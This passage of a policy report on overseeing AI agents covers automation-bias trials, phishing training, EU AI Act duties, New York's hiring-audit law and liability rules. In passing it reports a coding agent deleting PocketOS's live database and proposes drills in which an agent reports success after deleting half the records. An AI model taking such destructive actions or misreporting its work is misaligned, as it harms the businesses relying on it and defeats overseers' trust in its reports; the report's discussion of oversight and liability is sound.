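Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered diagnostic reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points, twice the average difference.

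Twenty hours of training therefore did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also had no group working without AI advice, so part of the difference may come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a colour-coded rating of each recommendation that combined assessments from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result shows that a better display can help people who have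 already had the training, much as Hossain's volunteers made fewer mistakes when they saw more facts. Because the ratings gave the physicians new information about which advice to doubt, the gain is not evidence that they became more vigilant.

Reviewers who know the subject are also better at catching an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An organisation may therefore gain more by choosing a reviewer who knows the database than by teaching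 someone unfamiliar with it about AI, although even an expert will miss some errors.

### Confidence is a poor measure of training

Employers often evaluate a course by asking participants how much they learned. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, give a reason to distrust their answers. They asked 410 human resources managers in Germany to rate their own AI literacy, then showed them a dashboard on which an AI system had ranked job applicants. The managers responded yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements about the dashboard, such as that the second-placed applicant had more suitable skills.

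Each manager then judged a second version with one of three kinds of explanation. One listed the features that had influenced the ranking, another described what would have changed it, and the third gave the system's general criteria. The table shows average scores out of five, before and after the explanation.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Influential features | What would change the ranking | General criteria |
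|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.73 → 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20 |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35 | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

In every group, the managers who rated their own literacy highest understood the original dashboard least. In one group, they scored barely above 1.67, the average expected from random guessing. Those managers also improved the most when they saw the influential features, but Kalff and Simbeck warn that their low starting score may be partly an accident of how the groups formed. The general criteria lowered scores at every level of literacy, yet managers with medium or high self-rated literacy liked the dashboard better with the criteria.

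Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. People who know something about AI may instead have answered from general knowledge when the screen did not contain the answer. Either would be dangerous in someone who approves an agent's actions. The study did not test any training, so it cannot show that courses cause overconfidence. Its results are still a good reason to end a course with a practical test instead of a satisfaction survey.

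### The phishing trial

Far more people have taken part in trials of security training. Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. Staff have to notice a rare dangerous item among many harmless ones, just as someone answering permission prompts does, although phishing is an attack rather than an accident.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed an eight-month randomised experiment in 2023 with more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. The security team sent everyone a simulated phishing email about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the control group, or a lesson if they were in one of the four other groups. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and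 was either about phishing in general or about the email they had just fallen for.

Averaged across the ten emails in the study, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (about 12.0% compared with 13.8%). The choice of email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy, and training made almost no difference to that rate.

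The hospital also required an annual security course. Employees who had taken it within the past month were about as likely to click on a phishing link as those who were overdue. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a second large study in which training was ineffective.

In the hospital trial, more than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who received one but did not finish it.

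The researchers did not randomise who finished the lesson, so the 19% may be due more to the kind of people who finished than to the lesson itself. Someone conscientious enough to answer every question may also read emails more carefully. Ho and colleagues reply that finishing a page of text brought no such benefit, even though conscientious people would presumably have finished that too. This is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught something. But they took more effort and fewer people finished them, so those who did may have been more careful than those who scrolled to the end of a page.

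### Practice with realistic failures

Each of the hospital's lessons followed a mistake the employee had just made. Supporters of practical training can argue for this approach on the grounds that most courses are lectures and that people learn more from making a realistic mistake in a safe place. Ho and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies of the method found clear benefits. Volunteers in one of those studies spent 15 minutes on the training, and few hospital employees spent close to that long. Simulation may teach people who take part properly, but hospital employees could easily close the lessons.

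What staff learn in training may also fade. In some of the studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months. In another, trained employees did no better than those who only received an email warning of the consequences of clicking, so the benefit may have come from the reminder. However, a study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. Organisations that invest in training probably invest in other protections too, which could explain that result.

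Medical teachers have started to design exercises for working with AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Trainers could adapt this for staff who work with agents by hiding a production key in a test system, or having the agent report success after deleting half the records, and checking whether the trainee notices.

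Practice seems more likely to help staff stop an agent and recover from its mistakes than to help them stay vigilant. A reviewer may have to stay alert for months to catch one bad request, and no exercise can keep anyone alert for that long. Cutting off an agent and restoring a database follow fixed steps, which people can write down and rehearse. This is an inference from how the tasks differ, and a company could test it by timing the same drill before training and six months later.

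In such a drill, a script deletes the records in a copy of the live system without warning. The person on duty has to cancel the agent's credentials, find the right backup and restore it to an empty machine while a colleague keeps time. The drill also tests the backup and the list of people to call, so it is useful even if nobody learns anything. The hospital researchers likewise preferred technical protection to more courses. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that they recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that will not work on fake sites. A company should run its first drill before the agent gets access to live data, because a backup that fails to restore does little harm at that stage.

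## Legal duties of providers and deployers

Most organisations that rehearse recovery, limit an agent's access or assign reviewers do so by choice. The EU's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for high-risk systems, those in the uses and products it regulates most strictly short of a ban. The duties depend more on a system's purpose than on the damage it could do, so they will cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that can delete a company's only database.

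### What providers must do

The provider has most of the duties because it designs the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording, including the July 2026 changes.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also consider what it learns from monitoring the system after sale. It must then reduce the risks until it can judge the residual risk acceptable. Where technically feasible, it must first remove or reduce a risk through design. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must also test the system against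 measures and probability thresholds it set beforehand.

This process resembles the voluntary assessments that IMDA and GovTech recommend, but it is narrower. The duty concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could comply without considering what lost data would cost a customer. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, a provider cannot remove a forgotten key from a customer's disk, although it could warn customers to look for one.

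Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can recognise dangerous situations and monitor its operation. For most systems, the Act does not specify how detailed these records must be. An investigator could reconstruct an accident from a log of every tool call and its result, but not from a list of the times the agent started and stopped.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the logs.

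Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Disconnecting the model may not be enough, because that could leave a database half-converted, which would not be a safe state.

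The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest part of Article 14, because the Pakistani trial of trained physicians suggests that awareness may not change what people do. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to measure how many errors overseers catch, although a regulator could ask for this evidence when judging whether oversight is effective.

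Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. For hiring systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

### What deployers must do

The deployer knows its own staff, data and computer systems, so Article 26 gives it duties that the provider could not perform.

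| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Builds in the means to understand, override and stop the system | Assigns people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Monitoring | Collects and reviews experience from customers | Watches the system in use, and suspends it on finding a serious risk |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

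A deployer that has reason to think the system presents such a risk must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

The requirement to support overseers could matter as much as the requirement to train them. The Act does not mention time for review, but an employer that gave a recruiter ten seconds to check each of an agent's rankings would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

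If a provider's instructions call for a person to review every action and the agent takes 300 actions a day, the deployer must pay for the reviews or break the rule. The provider can then blame the deployer for an accident that was predictable when the provider wrote the instructions. Deployers should read the instructions before signing the contract and estimate how many hours of oversight they would need to provide.

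The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A company that checks its records once a year might discover in December that an agent had corrupted them in March, and it would need at least nine months of logs to find out how.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also takes them on if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

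The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident. Suppose a company buys a general office agent to summarise documents, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. The company may now be the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It would then have to manage the risks, write the documentation and complete the conformity assessment for a product it did not build.

The original provider must normally supply technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. However, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. A customer that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to perform them. This is fair to a supplier whose customer ignored a clear warning, but it has serious consequences for a customer that did not notice the warning.

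A provider that builds a high-risk system from other companies' parts must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its model and tools about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. For a product like Cursor, which uses another company's model, such an agreement would settle in advance who explains the model's behaviour after an accident.

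### Dates and the rules that already apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which would have started on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain uses of AI, and the duty concerning staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
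| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, explains the delay. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies responsible for supervision and assessment, and this made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

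Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring agent released in November 2027 without the new protections. The exemption may not last long for agents, because providers often replace the model inside them and regulators may treat a new model as a significant design change.

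The rules for general-purpose models already apply to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code that these companies can follow to show compliance. A company that follows the code must assign people to oversee the large-scale risks from its most capable models, manage them, support and monitor that management, and provide assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

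*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This scrutiny could lead to safer models, but it would not reveal a badly configured backup at one of their customers.

### Classifying an agent with many uses

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because it protects the safety of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is hard to apply to an agent whose provider advertises it for almost any office task.

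The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking applicants.

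The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Neither the draft nor the final version can bind a court.

The proposal would stop providers from promoting a use in public and forbidding it in the small print. Its treatment of uses the provider never mentions is more doubtful. A provider could object that it never intended such a use, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose. If the Court of Justice agreed, far fewer general agents would be high-risk. If it sided with the Commission, providers would have to comply with the high-risk duties or exclude high-risk uses everywhere they describe the product. Many would probably exclude them because that is cheaper.

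Under the draft, the European Commission would also judge a combination of programs as one system, including an agentic system whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore could not avoid the duties by using one program to read applications, another to score them and a third to write the shortlist.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The draft is inconsistent about whether parts of agents can qualify. One paragraph seems to deny the exemption to any part of an agentic system. Others deny it only where the parts jointly influence a high-risk decision, and allow it for procedural functions that are genuinely separate. The narrower exclusion makes more sense, because under the broader one a program that only sorts files could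 become high-risk because an agent had called it.

Adding a human approver does not remove a system from the high-risk category, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from that classification.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under the draft guidelines, an agent that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the ranking influences whom the recruiter considers. An agent that only converts applications into a common file format could be exempt. An agent that profiles people is never exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work.

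In a hypothetical case, an agent screening job applicants misreads dates in an unfamiliar format and scores 300 experienced applicants as having no experience. If this happened in or after December 2027, the provider should already have tested for such errors and described the agent's remaining limits in its instructions. The employer should also have assigned a recruiter able to recognise an implausible score and overrule it. If everyone missed the error at first, the agent's logs could help the employer find the 300 applicants and reconsider them.

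Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI hiring app's interview questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A provider that tested its system with answers in the wrong language would probably have found this fault before any applicant did.

The employer's legal role depends on the agent it bought. If it bought a dedicated recruitment agent, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If it uses a general agent whose provider clearly and consistently ruled out its use for hiring, the employer probably becomes the provider under Article 25. If the exclusion appeared only in the small print, the draft guidelines treat the agent as high-risk from the start, and the employer remains a deployer. A personnel department is unlikely to know which case applies, so it should ask the supplier in writing before it uses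 the agent on real job applications.

### A coding agent that deletes a database

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act does not include writing software or maintaining databases. If a coding agent deleted a European company's live database, as happened to PocketOS in America, the company could go out of business even though the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not applied to the agent.

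The closest category is critical infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres, but it covers only safety components. Under the draft guidelines, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be one that an EU country has formally identified as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre would qualify. Systems that manage support tickets or optimise a network would not, and a coding agent is more like these.

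An agent in a car rental booking system is not a safety component under the Act, because the system is neither critical infrastructure nor a regulated product. This would be true even if a court accepted that a database is property under the Act's definition, which includes a component whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The draft guidelines, which predate the July amendment, count only physical damage to property.

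Under the Commission's approach to general agents, a coding agent could be high-risk if its provider advertised it for all kinds of office work and did not exclude hiring, because somebody might use it to rank applicants. The provider would then have to supply logs and a stop control, which might also help after a database accident. The provider's duty to manage risk under Article 9 would still concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so it could comply without making deletions reversible.

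The EU's AI Act leaves data protection law in force, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss and to be able to restore access to it promptly after an incident. A company that kept its only backups of customer bookings, which contain personal data, where an AI agent could delete them might therefore have broken the law, regardless of what software caused the loss.

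| Duty | Agent that screens applicants | Coding agent that deletes a database |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's risk management, logging and oversight design | From December 2027 | Normally none |
| Deployer's oversight, monitoring and log-keeping | From December 2027 | Normally none |
| AI literacy | Already applies | Already applies |
| Protection and recovery of personal data | Already applies | Already applies if the database holds personal data |

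Creating a high-risk category for agents that can irreversibly destroy business data would require new legislation, because the Commission may add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Legislators might reasonably leave such losses to contracts between companies, but small firms often have to accept a supplier's standard terms.

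### Binding and voluntary rules elsewhere

Singapore's voluntary framework covers both the hiring agent and the coding agent because it does not depend on a list of uses. A company that ignores it faces no penalty under the framework itself. The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for Australia's cyber security, and its partner agencies have also issued joint guidance on agentic AI. Officials can revise guidance faster than legislators can amend a statute, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But guidance is most likely to influence companies that were already trying to be careful.

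Some American rules are binding but much narrower. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and prohibit discriminatory uses. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

Older laws also apply to decisions that employers make with software. Consumer Reports describes a settlement between a tutoring company and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission brought the case under laws that are not specific to AI, accusing the company of using AI-powered software to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

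These American rules, like Annex III, protect people from unfair decisions. None of them would require PocketOS to separate its backups from its live database. Lawmakers have good reason to start with hiring, since an applicant cannot inspect the employer's software or negotiate over its use. A company that buys a coding agent can at least choose another product, although it may have little information for comparing products.

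### Compliance with New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless someone has audited the tools for bias and the employer has published the results. The audits compare outcomes by race and gender, so they would miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. When a report was missing, an outsider could not tell whether the employer was breaking the law, had decided that the law did not cover its tool, or used no such tool, so these figures do not show that the other employers broke the law.

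The city's enforcement agency had more power to investigate but seems to have made little use of it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

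RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases in their audit. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, and one company could account for several, but the difference still suggests that the agency's reviews missed a lot. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

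The New York evidence concerns paperwork and enforcement, so it does not show whether audited tools treated applicants more fairly, let alone whether a similar law would prevent accidents.

Under the AI Act, unlike New York's law, regulators will know which providers claim an exemption. A provider that considers an Annex III system exempt from the high-risk duties must record its reasons, register the system, and show its assessment to the authorities on request. Regulators may still miss a provider that never considered whether the duties apply, or an employer that has turned a general agent into a hiring system.

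### What agent developers disclose

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the high-risk duties because those duties have not taken effect. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers publish without being under those duties, covering 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They searched public sources for 45 facts about each agent and invited the developers to correct the results.

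Developers disclosed much less about safety than about matters such as features and prices. Information was missing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) on safety, evaluation and social impact, but for only 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%).

| Subject | Findings among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop; four had none despite acting autonomously |
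| Following its actions | Ten showed detailed records of actions; 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a limit |
| Confinement | Nine had documented sandboxes or similar isolation; nine had no documented guardrails |
| Safety tests | Developers of 25 published no internal results; 23 had no information on outside testing |

Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety document about the agent itself. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute for assessing accidents, because a model that performs well in conversation can still delete files if its harness gives it too much access.

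The index measures public disclosure up to the end of 2025, so it could make developers look less careful than they are. Some may give test results to customers privately, and the AI Act requires providers to give deployers instructions but does not require them to publish those instructions. Developers of only four agents sent substantive comments, so the researchers could not fill many gaps. But a small company choosing between agents usually has only the public information.

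The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found the same lack of safety information. The second edition covers fewer agents in more detail and uses different criteria, so comparing the two cannot show whether disclosure is improving.

Enterprise agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries missing. Many of these products let customers build their own agents and leave much of the safety work to the customer. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, customers decide whether an agent needs approval before it acts. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

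Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every customer's circumstances and that its customers cannot inspect the model. The AI Act's division of duties is harder to apply to agents like HubSpot's because neither the provider nor the customer knows enough to assess the whole agent. The customer has to tell the provider which systems the agent can reach, and the provider has to tell the customer how the agent tends to fail.

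### Minimum standards, cost and vague wording

The case for legal duties is strongest where buyers cannot judge safety for themselves. A provider that pays for testing and detailed logs may lose customers to a cheaper competitor whose agent looks just as good in a demonstration. An enforced legal minimum for testing and logging would prevent providers from saving money by leaving them out.

Compliance costs also affect competition. If documentation, testing and assessment cost €200,000, for example, a provider with 1,000 customers spends €200 per customer, while one with ten spends €20,000. The AI Act reduces this difference by letting small and medium-sized companies use simplified technical documentation, but they still have to test the system. Some will instead exclude high-risk uses, such as hiring, from their products. This may be the right choice for a provider that cannot make its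 agent safe enough for hiring, but it shifts the duties to any customer that uses the agent for hiring anyway.

Vague wording makes these costs harder to predict. The Act repeatedly requires "appropriate" measures, and the standards that should explain them are late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification, but the Commission published only a draft, more than three months late. A provider designing a product now cannot be sure what a regulator will expect in December 2027.

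A statute that listed forbidden commands would be more precise, but it would miss other ways of causing the same damage, as the Git rule at PocketOS did, and would take years to amend. Legislators can instead describe the result they want in broad terms, such as an agent that a person can stop safely, and leave the technical details to standards. This works only if the standards are ready before the duties take effect.

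The objection about paper compliance is more serious. Providers of hiring systems assess their own products, so a provider could write a persuasive risk assessment without improving the agent. The results in New York suggest that regulators may not notice when this happens.

But some of the duties are easy to test. An inspector can ask an employer to stop an agent halfway through a task and check whether the data are usable. The inspector can also choose a rejected applicant and ask for the log, or ask the person responsible for oversight when they last overruled the agent. An authority with few staff would learn more from an afternoon of these tests than from reading a long explanation of why the residual risk is acceptable.

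These tests would be just as useful for the coding agent, though no high-risk duty normally requires them. Its deployer can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to provide logs, a working stop control and clear instructions. A large customer may get these terms, but a firm the size of PocketOS will usually have to choose from what suppliers already offer.

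## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate somebody for harm. A supplier may have to pay for an accident even if its contract promises the customer very little. Regulation prescribes precautions, whereas liability lets companies choose their own and makes them pay when they choose badly. In principle, liability could therefore cover the coding agents that mostly fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. But it prevents accidents only if the payment is large and likely, and compensation for lost business data is often small and unlikely.

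### The negligence formula

In many legal systems, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if the burden of doing so (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, the right-hand side is the expected loss it would avoid.

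The invented company in the risk assessment example expected to lose $240,000 a year, and separate credentials cut that to $12,000. By Hand's test, the company would be negligent to go without the credentials if they cost less than $228,000 a year. Once it has them, it could decline to buy $15,000 backups without being negligent, because the backups would reduce its expected losses by only another $9,600. A company with neither precaution could not use that argument, because backups would save it far more.

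The answer also depends on the error rate, which nobody knows. If errors are ten times as common as the company assumed, it should have bought the backups as well. Courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have done, and seldom do this calculation. They also judge after the accident, when it looks more likely than it did before.

### When the company does not pay the full loss

Hand's test includes everyone's losses, but a company deciding what to buy may consider only its own. Suppose the credentials cost $100,000 a year, and each accident causes $250,000 in losses, of which the company bears $50,000 and its customers bear $200,000.

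| What the company pays per accident | Yearly saving from the credentials | Worth $100,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The full loss ($250,000) | $228,000 | Yes |
| Only its own loss ($50,000) | $45,600 | No |
| Its own loss, plus compensation in one case out of four ($100,000 on average) | $91,200 | No |
| Everything it owns ($60,000) | $54,720 at most | No |

In the third row, customers have a right to compensation but can prove the cause only a quarter of the time. This can happen when an agent keeps poor logs, even if nobody hides anything. In the last row, the court orders full compensation but the company goes bankrupt. It can lose its assets only once, so even $54,720 is too high. Larger awards would not change the company's decision, but compulsory insurance might if the insurer charged careless companies more.

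### Contract and negligence claims

A deployer that loses its own data normally looks first at its contract with the supplier. Business software contracts commonly cap compensation at the fees paid over a set period. With a cap of 12 months' fees, a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 of a $250,000 loss. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap.

Contracts can also put the loss on the user. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The bank is also blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). The block is better at preventing accidents because it applies even to customers who never read the warning.

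People with no contract can sue for negligence, but courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A traveller who arrived at a rental desk after the PocketOS deletion and had to pay more for another car would have suffered a purely financial loss.

A company may take every reasonable precaution and still have an accident. Under a negligence rule, the victim then bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a lawyer's commentary, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects juries to be less forgiving of companies and to treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If Monroy is right, companies that document their controls will have an advantage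 in court.

### Is an agent like an employee?

An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. It would be odd if a company could escape this responsibility by replacing a clerk with an AI agent, since the company still profits from the work and decides what the agent may access.

The rule does not transfer easily to AI agents, though, because it makes the employer answer for a wrong that the employee committed, and an agent is not a legal person that can commit one. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), says that an agent could even do something that would be a crime for a person, and nobody would be liable under current American law. A court could fill the gap by asking whether the agent's action would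 have been negligent if a person had done it. Deleting a live database to clear a login fault would clearly be negligent by that test.

The best-known early case did not address the question. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

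In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website. He found that Air Canada had failed in its duty to take reasonable care to make the site accurate, and that it could not expect customers to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

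The small-claims decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's false statement rather than an action. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and not producing the contract terms it relied on. The reasoning is still useful, because a company will struggle to argue that an agent on its own website is a separate party responsible for its own conduct.

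The incentive can also be weak when the sum is this small. If 1,000 customers had received the same wrong answer and each lost the same amount, they would have lost about C$651,000 in total. If only ten had gone to the tribunal, the airline would have paid about C$6,500 in damages.

Later rulings also suggest that companies can be liable for their AI systems, but they do not settle who pays for an agent's actions. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that the supplier acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. In May 2025, the court let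 an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a wider group. Neither Workday ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that is alleged to have caused harm. These defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law covers both providers and deployers.

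AB 316 creates no new right to compensation. A claimant alleging negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Legislature clarified these defences by amending the bill in September 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version, while a federation of labour unions supported it.

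Companies could still use part of the banned defence by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. They can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but they can argue that nobody could have expected a coding agent to pick up a key from an unrelated file. That argument gets weaker as more accidents become public. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted, which seems right.

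### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under product liability, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by such products. The Directive replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It treats AI providers as manufacturers, along with companies that sell another firm's agent under their own name.

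A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of other products connected to it and its foreseeable use, which can include a user's ordinary lapses of attention. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This addresses the foreseeability argument that California leaves open.

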